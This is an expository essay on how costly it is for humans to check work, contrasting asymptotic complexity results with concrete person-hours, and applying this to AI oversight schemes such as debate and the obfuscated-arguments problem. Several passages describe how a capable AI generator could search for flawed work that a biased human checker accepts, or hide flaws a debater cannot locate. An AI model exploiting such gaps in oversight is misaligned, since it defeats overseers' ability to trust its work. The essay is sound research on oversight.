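# Concrete verification costs versus asymptotic complexity separations

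## What "easy to check" means in theory and for a person

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory and other resources a problem takes, and above all how those amounts grow with the size of the problem. One of its best-known ideas is that an answer can be much easier to check than to find. Solving a Sudoku may take an hour, but checking the rows, columns and boxes of a finished grid takes a minute. Most theorists believe that this gap is real and very large for many problems, though nobody has proved it.

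People who must decide whether to trust an AI system's work may be unable to do that work themselves, but they can still oversee it if judging is easier than doing. Researchers who study AI oversight rely on this idea. In debate, for instance, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, who weighs the arguments instead of doing the task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of failures and safeguards in AI agents, rates the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical.

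This raises the questions of how to measure the effort a check takes a person, and whether the theory, which concerns growth with input size, predicts that effort at the sizes people meet. In what follows, the generator is the person or system that produces something, the artifact is the thing produced (an answer, a program, a proof, a report), and the checker is the person or system that decides whether to accept the artifact.

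### Finding and checking: P and NP

Take a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false:

(a or b or not c) and (not a or c or d) and (not b or c or not d)

The formula is true only if every bracket, or clause, is true, and a clause is true if at least one of its terms is. Setting a and c to true and b and d to false makes all three clauses true, so this choice of values is called a satisfying assignment. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most three terms per clause has a satisfying assignment.

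Four variables allow 16 assignments, few enough for anyone to try them all, and $n$ variables allow $2^n$. A computer that tries a billion assignments a second would need about 13 days for 50 variables and about 40 trillion years for 100. But checking one proposed assignment for a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses means looking up at most 1,200 terms. A computer does that in far less than a second, and a person taking five seconds a term could do it in 100 minutes.

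P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes on any input of length n is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short certificates that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For 3-SAT, the certificate is a satisfying assignment. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an algorithm can work out the answer in polynomial time without a certificate.

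The definition of NP also requires that when the true answer is no, no certificate passes the check. If a formula has no satisfying assignment, any assignment a dishonest generator offers will violate at least one clause, and the verifier (the theorists' name for their idealised checker) will reject it. The verifier therefore does not have to trust the generator or know how it found the answer.

The definition is also one-sided. A satisfying assignment proves that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows of an equally short kind of proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives an example of the difference. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units, and anyone with the map data could check the length by adding up the legs. Researchers did not prove that no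 shorter trip exists until May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on a single computer.

Much of what an overseer wants to know resembles the harder question. A single failing input certifies that a program has a bug, but the claim that it has no bugs covers every possible input and in general has no short certificate.

### Growth rates and the line at polynomial time

Theorists began using polynomial time as the standard for efficiency in the 1960s. In 1965 Jack Edmonds had a method for pairing up the points of a network but no word for what made it better than listing every possible pairing, since the dictionary defined "efficient" only as "adequate in operation or performance". Recht (2026) tells this story in *Galactus the Devourer* while complaining that complexity theorists went on to solve the puzzles their definitions created and forgot the practical problem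 behind them.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson uses arithmetic to illustrate the line between efficient, polynomial-time algorithms and inefficient ones. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about $n^2$ steps. To split an n-digit number into its prime factors, the fastest method he cites takes about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps, which theorists class as inefficient. He defends the line by arguing that it hardly depends on the details of the machine, and that a polynomial-time algorithm that calls another polynomial-time algorithm still runs in polynomial time. He acknowledges that an algorithm taking $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential but would beat one taking $n^{10000}$ steps at any practical size. He answers that polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice" so often that theorists grew comfortable treating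 the two as the same.

All such statements are asymptotic, meaning they describe a trend as n increases without limit and leave out constant factors. An asymptotic separation is a proved or conjectured gap between two growth rates, here those of the computation needed to find an answer and the computation needed to check it.

For 3-SAT the size of that gap has recently changed. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm that was already faster than trying every assignment. Its running time grows as $\varphi^n$, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. At a billion steps a second, that would cut the 100-variable case from 40 trillion years to roughly 25,000. Many theorists assumed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that the worst case takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026 the AI companies OpenAI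 and Anthropic each published an algorithm that would refute it. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), gives OpenAI's bound as $(n+m)^{O(1)}\,2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ for n variables and m clauses. The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, so the running time is below every exponential of the form $2^{cn}$ but far above every polynomial. Fortnow had not verified the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, are facilitating an independent examination with Ryan Williams, though Eurasia Review cautions that taking part does not amount to certifying the result.

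### Why P versus NP is still a conjecture

Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT or proved that none exists. In *P Versus NP*, Richard Karp recalls building on Stephen Cook's 1971 paper about satisfiability. Researchers have since used Karp's technique to show that thousands of problems from mathematics, engineering and commerce are NP-complete, meaning that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP.

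Opinion leans heavily towards P ≠ NP. William Gasarch has polled researchers three times. *Guess Which Way?* (2024), a blog post, gives the share who believed the classes to be different as 61% in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Gasarch's summary on the blog *Computational Complexity* (2019) puts the 2019 figure at about 80%, rising to 99% among respondents who, in his judgement, had thought about the problem a lot. The 2019 poll drew 124 replies through an online survey service (Gasarch 2019).

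Gasarch gives two reasons for the belief, neither of them a proof, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Many people have looked for a fast algorithm and failed, and a fast algorithm for satisfiability would make every problem in NP easy, which he finds hard to believe. Long failure to find a faster algorithm was also a reason to believe the exponential time hypothesis, so the first reason should probably count for less than it did.

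A proof of P ≠ NP would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that the field has no good approach to doing so and that he does not expect to see one succeed in his lifetime. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the size of algebraic formulas and circuits. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, theorists have regarded this statement as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. Aaronson is more hopeful than Fortnow, and *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) quotes him as feeling in his bones that a proof of P ≠ NP is not far off.

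Even a proof that settled P versus NP might change little in practice. Fortnow points out that P = NP could hold with an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP could hold while existing solvers work well on the formulas people care about.

### A polynomial-time check that takes five months

"Polynomial time" means only that the checking time doesn't grow explosively with the length of the input. A derivation might have 100,000 steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a simple rule. The checker reads each step once, so the time grows in direct proportion to the derivation's length, which is about as slow as growth gets. A program that checks a million steps a second finishes in a tenth of a second.

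A person who spends 30 seconds on each of the 100,000 steps needs about 833 hours, or nearly 21 weeks at 40 hours a week, without rereading anything. The 30 seconds is an assumption, and measured reading speeds vary with the material, but the total changes in proportion, to about 278 hours at ten seconds a step or 3,333 at two minutes. At 30 seconds a step, the person is thirty million times slower than the program, a constant factor that asymptotic notation drops.

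Slightly faster growth in the work would make the check too long for any person to finish. Suppose the checker must also compare every step with every other step to make sure that no two conflict. This quadratic check is still polynomial, but it involves about 5 billion pairs. At one second per pair, a person working without sleep would need about 158 years.

One derivation of this size is the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released in November 2026. It runs to about 17 million lines, and software certified it in a day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A human reader spending 30 seconds on each line would need about 142,000 hours.

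The same proportionality appears in *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical model of human effort in work done with AI. In the model, when software cannot check the output and a person must review it, human effort grows linearly with the size of the task. Better automatic checking reduces the effort per unit of work, but the growth remains linear. This result comes from a model, and the effort per unit for real artifacts has to be measured.

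### Concrete checking cost

The 833 hours measure the time spent checking but not how thorough the check was. A second reader who skims the same derivation at three seconds a step finishes in 83 hours, a tenth of the time, but may catch no errors.

Concrete checking cost is therefore three numbers, reported together for an artifact of a stated size:

- the person-hours that the check takes;
- the miss rate, which is the share of faulty artifacts, or of faults, that the checker lets through;
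- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound artifacts that the checker rejects.

A worthless checker can look excellent if any one of time spent, false alarms and missed faults is left out. Someone can accept everything unread, which takes no time and never raises a false alarm, or reject everything unread, which takes no time and never misses a fault.

The miss rate also depends on the unit counted. If a report contains three faults and the checker finds one and sends the report back, the miss rate is zero counted by reports and two thirds counted by faults. False alarms accumulate in long artifacts. Suppose a careful reader wrongly objects to one sound step in 10,000, independently from step to step. Over 100,000 sound steps, the reader will raise about ten mistaken objections, and the chance of raising none is roughly 1 in 22,000. If one objection is enough for rejection, this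 reader will reject almost every sound derivation of that length. In practice somebody would look into each objection, which adds to the checking time.

Counts of reviewed items have the same weakness as hours. An AI system at the payments company Stripe reportedly produces more than 1,300 pull requests (proposed code changes) a week, which then go through human review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) objects that this figure doesn't show the depth of review, the defects that escaped, or whether the review ever changed a verdict. It also treats skimming as a choice in which the reviewer weighs the effort of a proper look against its likely benefit. A short reading time may mean that the artifact was easy or that the reader stopped caring.

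### How a human checker differs from the verifier

The verifier in the definition of NP is a fixed algorithm. It reads whatever it needs to, applies the same rule from the first line to the last, and never makes a mistake. A human checker differs from it in at least four ways.

The hours people have for checking do not grow with the amount of work to be checked. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the labour of AI agents as an industrial process that can scale without bound and oversight as a human process that cannot, and concludes that the share of activity anybody can verify shrinks towards zero. This is the long-run limit of an economic model, which does not predict when it will be reached, but the underlying arithmetic is hard to dispute, since a team with 833 hours can read one 100,000-step derivation but not two.

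People's attention also lapses when they check work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a verbose display of the agent's steps alongside summaries missed small errors that had large effects. The verifier in complexity theory, by contrast, rejects an assignment that makes one clause in 400 false just as it rejects one that makes 200 false.

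A person may also reach different verdicts on the same input on different days, and two competent people may disagree. Complexity theory allows randomized verifiers, whose verdicts can also vary, but repeating the check with fresh random bits can make the chance of error as small as desired because the errors of separate runs are independent. A person who misunderstood a definition on the first reading will probably still misunderstand it on the second, so rereading by the same person reduces error less than the theory of repeated checks would suggest.

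Bias is the remaining difference, and it weakens the analogy most. A biased checker's errors lean in one direction, for instance towards accepting work that is fluent or that confirms what the checker already thought. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* reports that, in experiments on people's acceptance of incorrect AI output, participants engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of a mistake were more noticeable. Adding AI checkers does not automatically help, since *Some Simple Economics of AGI* notes that a checker with the same blind spots as the generator will make correlated errors. For a person with a steady bias, the second half of the definition of NP no longer holds, because there may well be a wrong artifact that passes, and a capable generator that gains from acceptance has a reason to look for it.

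## What asymptotic results imply at a fixed problem size

An overseer has to check an artifact of one particular size, but an asymptotic result on its own implies nothing about any particular size. When theorists state that an algorithm takes on the order of $n^2$ steps, they mean that for some fixed numbers c and $n_0$, the algorithm takes at most $cn^2$ steps on every input of length $n_0$ or more. The definition doesn't limit how large either number can be. If c is $10^{40}$, the algorithm could take too long for anyone to see it finish. If $n_0$ is $10^{40}$, the bound doesn't apply to any input that anyone will ever have.

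A lookup table illustrates the same point for hard problems. There are finitely many inputs up to any chosen length N, so a program could in principle store all their answers and reply in about the time it takes to read the input. On longer inputs it could try every possibility. Its running time would still grow like that of exhaustive search, even though it is fast on every input up to length N. A proof that P ≠ NP would therefore not rule out a program that quickly solves every 3-SAT formula up to length N, however large N is.

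Aaronson applies this argument to conversation. A person decides whether someone else is conscious after exchanging far fewer than $10^{20}$ bits with them, so a finite table of replies to every possible conversation of that length would pass any such test. The table could not fit in the observable universe. Even a table for 300-bit inputs would need about $2 \times 10^{90}$ entries, roughly ten billion times the usual estimate of the number of atoms there. Nobody could build most such tables, but they show that a growth rate yields a prediction for a given input only when combined with something else, such as a constant or a limit on the machine's size.

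### Constants and exponents

In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in on the order of $n \log n$ steps, compared with $n^2$ for the school method. That is the slowest growth anyone has achieved, and many researchers think it is the slowest possible. Nobody uses the method. It relies on Fourier transforms in 1,729 dimensions, and in the published proof it replaces ordinary methods only for numbers with more than $2^{1729^{12}}$ binary digits, where the exponent is about $7 \times 10^{38}$.

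The algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 probably has the same defect. The exponent in its running time is on the order of $n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$. If the hidden constant is 1, the logarithms are to base 2, and we ignore the polynomial factor, this exponent is larger than $n$ for formulas with between 16 and 65,536 variables, so the algorithm is slower than trying every assignment. It does not permanently overtake the 1985 algorithm, whose time grows as $1.618^n$, until the formula has about $5 \times 10^{25}$ variables, a size at which neither could finish. The true constant may not be 1, but it would have to be very small for the algorithm to speed up any real calculation.

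A problem with no polynomial-time algorithm can also be solvable in practice at a fixed size. If P ≠ NP, the best algorithm for 3-SAT might take only $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, which grows faster than every polynomial. For 100 variables that is about $2 \times 10^{13}$ steps, or five and a half hours at a billion steps a second. Aaronson illustrates the weakness of the polynomial standard by comparing $1.00000001^n$ steps with $n^{10000}$ steps. The exponential count stays below the polynomial count until $n$ reaches about 31 trillion.

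### Aaronson's defence of the theory

Aaronson puts this objection first among four common criticisms of complexity theory. He concedes that, logically, asymptotic statements need not imply anything about the sizes people care about, and that no finite amount of data can confirm or refute them. The other criticisms are that the field rests on unproved conjectures, studies too narrow a kind of computer, and considers only the worst inputs. He thinks the last two have lost much of their force since the 1980s.

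His defence is that science always works with approximate theories, and that anyone who rejects the conclusions of the best available theory should explain why. He gives the example of someone who believes that quantum computers will never have a practical advantage. That person can say that quantum mechanics is wrong, that ordinary computers have fast algorithms nobody has found, or that the overheads of a quantum machine will always cancel its advantage. The theory's practical value is that it makes people choose between definite claims, each of which an experiment or a proof might refute.

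This is a good defence against dismissing the theory, but it does not make the theory a measurement of how long a particular computation takes. The main evidence for treating polynomial time as practical is the track record of algorithms running on computers. In the last section's example, a person checking a derivation was thirty million times slower than a program. An algorithm with an ordinary constant factor on a computer can easily have an impractically large one when a person carries it out, so this track record gives little support to a claim about human checkers.

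Aaronson would like philosophers to explain what it means for an asymptotic claim to make a prediction, how a finite number of observations could support it or rule it out, and why algorithms with running times like $n^{10000}$ so rarely turn up. A partial answer is that people use asymptotic claims together with an unstated assumption that the constants are ordinary and that the growth seen so far will continue. Any application depends mostly on that assumption, which observations can test over the range measured.

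### A theorem about 610 symbols

In at least one case, theorists have proved a lower bound for inputs that fit on half a page. *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* (Stockmeyer and Meyer, 2002) works out the input length at which an exponential lower bound begins to matter for a logic called WS1S (the weak monadic second-order theory of one successor). The proof first appeared in Stockmeyer's 1974 doctoral thesis.

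Sentences in this logic are about the whole numbers from 0 upwards and finite sets of them. They can state that one number is less than another or that a number belongs to a set, and they can use "for every" and "there is". For example, one true sentence says that every non-empty finite set of numbers has a largest member. The problem is to decide whether a given sentence is true, and an algorithm for this has been known since about 1960.

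Running time is not a useful measure at a fixed input length, because a table can answer any finite set of questions quickly. Stockmeyer and Meyer instead counted the gates in a Boolean circuit, a network in which each gate combines two bits into one. A table built as a circuit needs gates for its entries, so this measure accounts for its size. They proved that any circuit that correctly decides every sentence of up to 610 symbols has more than $10^{125}$ gates. The input is only 3,660 bits long, since each of the alphabet's 63 symbols takes six bits. They estimated that the known universe has room for at most $10^{125}$ tightly packed protons.

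The proof starts from the fact that there are far more yes-or-no functions of m bits than circuits of a given moderate size, so some functions need larger circuits. A short sentence in the logic can define the first such function in a fixed ordering and state that its value on an input x is yes. Most of the sentence stays the same as m grows, and the part that names x needs only about 0.3 symbols per bit, so 610 symbols are enough for a hard function of 431 bits. Suppose a small circuit could decide all sentences of that length. Adding another small circuit in front of it to write x into the sentence would give a circuit that computes the hard function with fewer gates than it needs, which is a contradiction.

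Because the proof is explicit, anyone can calculate the bound at other lengths. A commenter on *P=NP* (2017), a post on a complexity theory blog, calculated that the bound is already about $10^{80}$ gates at 564 symbols. By the same formulas, the theorem first applies at 482 symbols, where the bound is about 8.6 billion gates, and most additional symbols multiply it by roughly ten.

Stockmeyer and Meyer point out that their theorem guarantees only that a smaller circuit gets at least one sentence wrong. Because a table of corrections could fix a circuit that errs on few sentences, they can also show that a circuit wrong on at most $10^{121}$ sentences must still have at least $10^{124}$ gates. But there are about $10^{1097}$ strings of 610 symbols, and they call $10^{121}$ an insignificant fraction of the sentences. Whether any fixed proportion of sentences must be hard was an open question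 when they wrote.

The theorem also does not show that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Meyer had already shown that no algorithm decides WS1S within any fixed stack of exponentials ($2^n$, $2^{2^n}$ and so on). If true sentences always had short certificates that were easy to check, a program could try every certificate in exponential time, which would contradict Meyer's result. WS1S is therefore hard to check as well as hard to decide. A theorem of this kind would be much more useful to an overseer if it covered a problem whose answers are easy to check.

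### Why such bounds are rare

Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for a problem in NP. The proof for WS1S works because short sentences can describe enormous computations, and Stockmeyer and Meyer note that this does not seem possible with NP-complete problems. There is also a formal obstacle, which Williams describes in *Some Ways of Thinking Algorithmically About Impossibility*. Many proofs in complexity theory would remain valid if every computer had an extra instruction that answered some fixed kind of question in a single step, whatever the instruction did. But some of these instructions make P and NP equal and others make them different, so no proof of that kind can settle whether P equals NP.

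The lower bounds that researchers can prove for NP are tiny by comparison. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, November 2026) proves that deciding 3-SAT for formulas written in n bits takes at least 17n/7 gates, minus a correction that shrinks relative to n as n grows. The elementary bound was n − 1. For formulas with 127 clauses and up to 127 variables, which are encoded in 3,048 bits, the new bound's leading term is about 7,400 gates, or fewer than three per input bit.

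The records for other explicit functions are not much higher. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) reports that the record in April was 3.1n gates, for a function in P, and that nobody could identify a function in NP that needs 10n gates. A later preprint by Mishra and Santhanam raised the record, to 4n according to Yianni and Allahyar and to 3.5n according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026). With either figure, theorists can prove far less about 3-SAT at a given size than they believe, although a counting argument shows that most functions need exponentially many gates.

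### Concrete security in cryptography

Cryptographers need numerical security bounds at fixed sizes because every key has a fixed length, and they get them by relying on unproven assumptions. Under the asymptotic definition, a system is secure if every polynomial-time attacker's chance of success becomes negligible as the key grows, which does not help anyone decide whether to use a 128-bit key. Under the concrete definition, a system is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who performs at most t operations succeeds with probability greater than ε. If guessing keys is the only way to attack a cipher with 128-bit keys, an attacker who tries $2^{80}$ keys has a $2^{-48}$ chance of success, or about one in 280 trillion.

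Numbers like these can become obsolete while the asymptotic results stay the same. The DES cipher, a United States standard from the 1970s, had 56-bit keys, which gives about $7 \times 10^{16}$ possible keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days. Trying every key still takes time exponential in the key's length, but 56 bits had become too short to be secure.

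Factoring shows why the concrete approach needs more than the asymptotic formula. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed answer takes a split second, about a million single-digit multiplications by the school method, but finding the answer is practically impossible. The last section gave the running time of the fastest known factoring method as about $2^{n^{1/3}}$ steps. Taken literally, that is about 6,200 steps for a 2,000-digit number, far fewer than checking the answer takes. The short formula leaves out a constant and a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Including both raises the estimate to between $10^{57}$ and $10^{58}$ steps, and even this fuller formula omits a term that vanishes only as n grows.

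Cryptographers therefore calibrate their formulas against actual attacks. In 2020 a team factored a 250-digit number with about 2,700 core-years of computing. The American standards agency NIST estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit number, which has 617 digits, would take about $2^{112}$ operations, or some 165 million years at $10^{18}$ operations a second. None of this proves that a faster attack is impossible. One example of a bound that Williams merely hopes is true is that no circuit of $10^6$ gates can factor 2,048-bit integers.

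Proofs are still useful for connecting one estimate to another. A cryptographer may show that anyone who breaks a system could solve the underlying problem with some extra work. Any polynomial amount of extra work is acceptable in the asymptotic theory, but the concrete theory has to count it. If turning a break into a solution multiplies the work by $2^{40}$, then a problem that takes $2^{112}$ operations guarantees only that breaking the system takes at least $2^{72}$ operations.

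Concrete estimates of key strength in cryptography are a useful model for claims about human checking. The effort needed to check an artifact of a stated size corresponds to the effort needed for the best known attack on a key of a stated length. An estimate of checking effort also needs a date, because generators improve just as attacks do.

### Hard problems with easy instances

Cryptographers choose their keys at random so that nearly all of them are hard to break. Most practical problems have more structure than random keys, and that structure often makes them easy. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of places is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, and the number of possible trips through 24,978 places in Sweden has nearly 99,000 digits. Researchers still found the shortest trip and proved that it was the shortest, as the last section described.

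Similarly, engineers checking chips and software routinely use programs called SAT solvers to decide the satisfiability of formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables. In these formulas, fixing one variable often forces the values of many others. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it records the combination of choices that caused it and avoids that combination from then on.

The same programs can fail on small formulas, so size is a poor guide to difficulty even within a single problem. For example, a formula stating that 21 pigeons fit into 20 holes with no two sharing is obviously false and needs only 420 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that, for formulas of this family, the inference rule most solvers rely on needs a number of steps that grows exponentially.

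Aaronson answers the complaint about worst cases by pointing to a large body of work on average-case difficulty, much of it driven by cryptography. Almost all complexity theorists believe that some NP problems are hard on average. But he concedes that the instances that "normally arise in practice" are hard to define, and a theorem cannot cover them without a definition.

When solvers can find answers with little computation, an overseer gains less by checking work instead of doing it. The instances that arise in practice also depend on who supplies them. If a generator searches for bad work that its checker will accept, the worst case matters again.

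### The dispute over checking and generating

The disagreement over how far the theory applies to AI oversight became public in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued that people could not verify the plans a very capable AI system would propose. In June of that year Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the claim probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in research and development "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He appealed to practical experience and did not mention complexity theory.

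Later that year another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, argued that people believe checking is generally easier than finding because they think too much about P and NP. NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show that checking is easier than finding among problems selected for being easy to check. As a counterexample, he noted that writing a program that eventually halts is trivial, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

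Christiano replied that if someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, it is easy to make one twelve inches tall. Checking a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take precise instruments and a careful definition of "tall", but the person who asked for it can reject it and ask for more sand. Similarly, someone who wants a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt. Christiano added that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing it, that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it, and that people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

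Wentworth answered that these cases look easy because people tolerate mistakes. Reviewers are not expected to catch every problem, and few would feel competent if missing one carried a death sentence. He thinks checking is hard when there is an adversary and the claim covers all possible inputs. Writing secure software is easier than verifying that given software is secure, because the author can avoid risky constructions, while the checker has to rule out every attack. Sending back suspicious work doesn't help much against a generator that searches for work that looks fine.

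Christiano granted that verifying arbitrary software is much harder than writing secure software. He said that if the penalty for errors in papers were death, no one would be competent to write papers either, and that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching fraud. He thought most of the difficulty arises because the attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender must search everywhere. Another AI system can take over the search. Checking a correct report of a vulnerability is usually easy, because someone can try the attack. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, also argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people are bad at finding bugs in a large code base but can much more easily judge whether a possible bug is real once a second model points it out.

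Another participant in the discussion defended the complexity-theoretic version, arguing that checking the answer to a fixed yes-or-no question never takes more computation than solving it, since the checker can ignore the proposed answer and solve the problem again. This is correct but offers a human overseer little reassurance, because it assumes that the checker can run the generator's algorithm. It also does not conflict with Wentworth's example, because writing a program that halts is a different task from deciding whether a given program halts.

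Complexity theory and computability theory show that some problems have short certificates, that the halting problem has no general checker, and that a checker with the generator's abilities can always redo the work. None of these results determines how much work it takes to check a research plan or a code base, which is what Christiano and Wentworth disagree about. Their claims about reviewers, fraud and secure software rest on experience, which depends heavily on which property people check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, although anyone can quickly see whether it works. But seeing the photographs load does not show whether the site leaks passwords. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later traced much of the disagreement to whether checking is generally easy, and wrote that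 if it is, delegation is viable in a deep and general sense.

They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Christiano asked for an example of software with a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had reported it. Wentworth replied that nobody would notice most of the flaws that are truly hard to check, so failing to see any is weak evidence that they are rare. He cited jury trials, where ordinary people fail to recognise a sound objection even when a lawyer explains it. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take one hour to recognise, or ten, or a hundred, in fields such as software where running the code eventually settles who was right. He had looked at some entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone pointed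 it out.

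## Theorems that count how much a judge must inspect

Christiano and Leike suggested that one AI system could search another's work for flaws, so that people would only have to decide whether a reported flaw is real. Debate turns this suggestion into a game with fixed rules, so theorists can prove how much of an argument the judge must inspect. That amount is closer to a number of person-hours than a growth rate is.

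### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI agents. Both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving, Christiano and Amodei say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a particular setting.

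Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, debate before a judge where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears only this one chain of objections and replies, although the full case for either place is a huge tree of points and counterpoints. If both agents choose their strongest move at every turn, the outcome of that chain is evidence about the whole tree.

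To find out how far this could reach, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and assumed that the agents play perfectly. Alone, the judge can solve problems in P. With one agent supplying answers to check, it can solve problems in NP. With two opposing agents, and a number of turns that may grow polynomially with the length of the question, it can solve problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. PSPACE contains NP, and most theorists believe it is much larger.

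For example, Alice states how many primes there are below $2^{100}$ and how many of them lie in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about 100 rounds a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts, whereas the fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about $2^{50}$ (a million billion) steps.

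They call these results "analogies only" because nobody expects a trained AI system to solve every problem in PSPACE. Their one experiment used a small image classifier as the judge. It identified 59.4% of handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. In the debates, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing the six pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge sided with the honest debater on 88.9% of images.

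The theorem limits the judge's work only to a polynomial amount, which can mean months of reading, as the 100,000-step derivation showed. It also assumes the judge never makes a mistake.

### A constant number of human judgments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, began counting the judgments that people have to make. They model human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time. The standard theorem on interactive proofs, known since the early 1990s, is that a single untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of the answer to any PSPACE problem by answering a series of questions. That theorem needs a precise mathematical description of every step, so it fails when some steps consult a black box. Having two provers compete avoids this problem.

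In the basic protocol, one debater writes out the whole argument, the other picks a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes $T$ steps, the honest debater does on the order of $T \log T$ work, while the number of human judgments does not grow with $T$. In principle, a person could supervise the drafting of a contract of any length by judging a fixed number of sentences. People make these judgments only during training. Afterwards, users trust an answer unless the opposing debater objects.

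As in the last section, a quantity called "constant" can still be large. People disagree about hard questions, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse an oracle whose answers are random. In their example, an AI system surveys the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and must exclude studies with clear methodological flaws. It claims that three quarters of people would find a flaw in a certain study. If its opponent disputes this, human raters judge the study, and the first system wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

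The proof sets the number of ratings at $192d^2 \log 100$, where d is 150K and K measures how strongly the final result responds to small shifts in human judgment. With K = 1 and natural logarithms, that is about 20 million ratings of one disputed step, which would take 55,000 hours at ten seconds each. Constants in proofs are usually much larger than practice requires, and an ordinary poll of about 290 raters could estimate a share near three quarters to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. But if each rater needs two hours to read the study, settling that dispute takes 580 hours. The theorem guarantees that the rating time will not grow with the length of the survey, but it does not guarantee that rating will take less time than reading the survey.

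### Flaws that neither debater can find

Doubly-efficient debate also requires an argument that people could check in full if they had the time. For a large code change, the debater would need to document every part of it in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate avoids this because Alice splits a claim into a few subclaims, Bob chooses one to dispute, and Alice then splits only that one.

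In 2020, Beth Barnes described a weakness of recursive debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) explains it with prime numbers. Let x be the product of two very large random primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that x is not prime, but neither can factor it. Alice falsely claims that x is prime, divides the numbers below x into intervals, and claims that no interval contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these subclaims is false but can't tell which without factoring x. If each split has ten parts, one of them false, and Bob guesses every time, he reaches the flaw after five rounds in only one of 100,000 debates on average. The problem also occurs outside arithmetic, since it arose by itself in Barnes's experiments.

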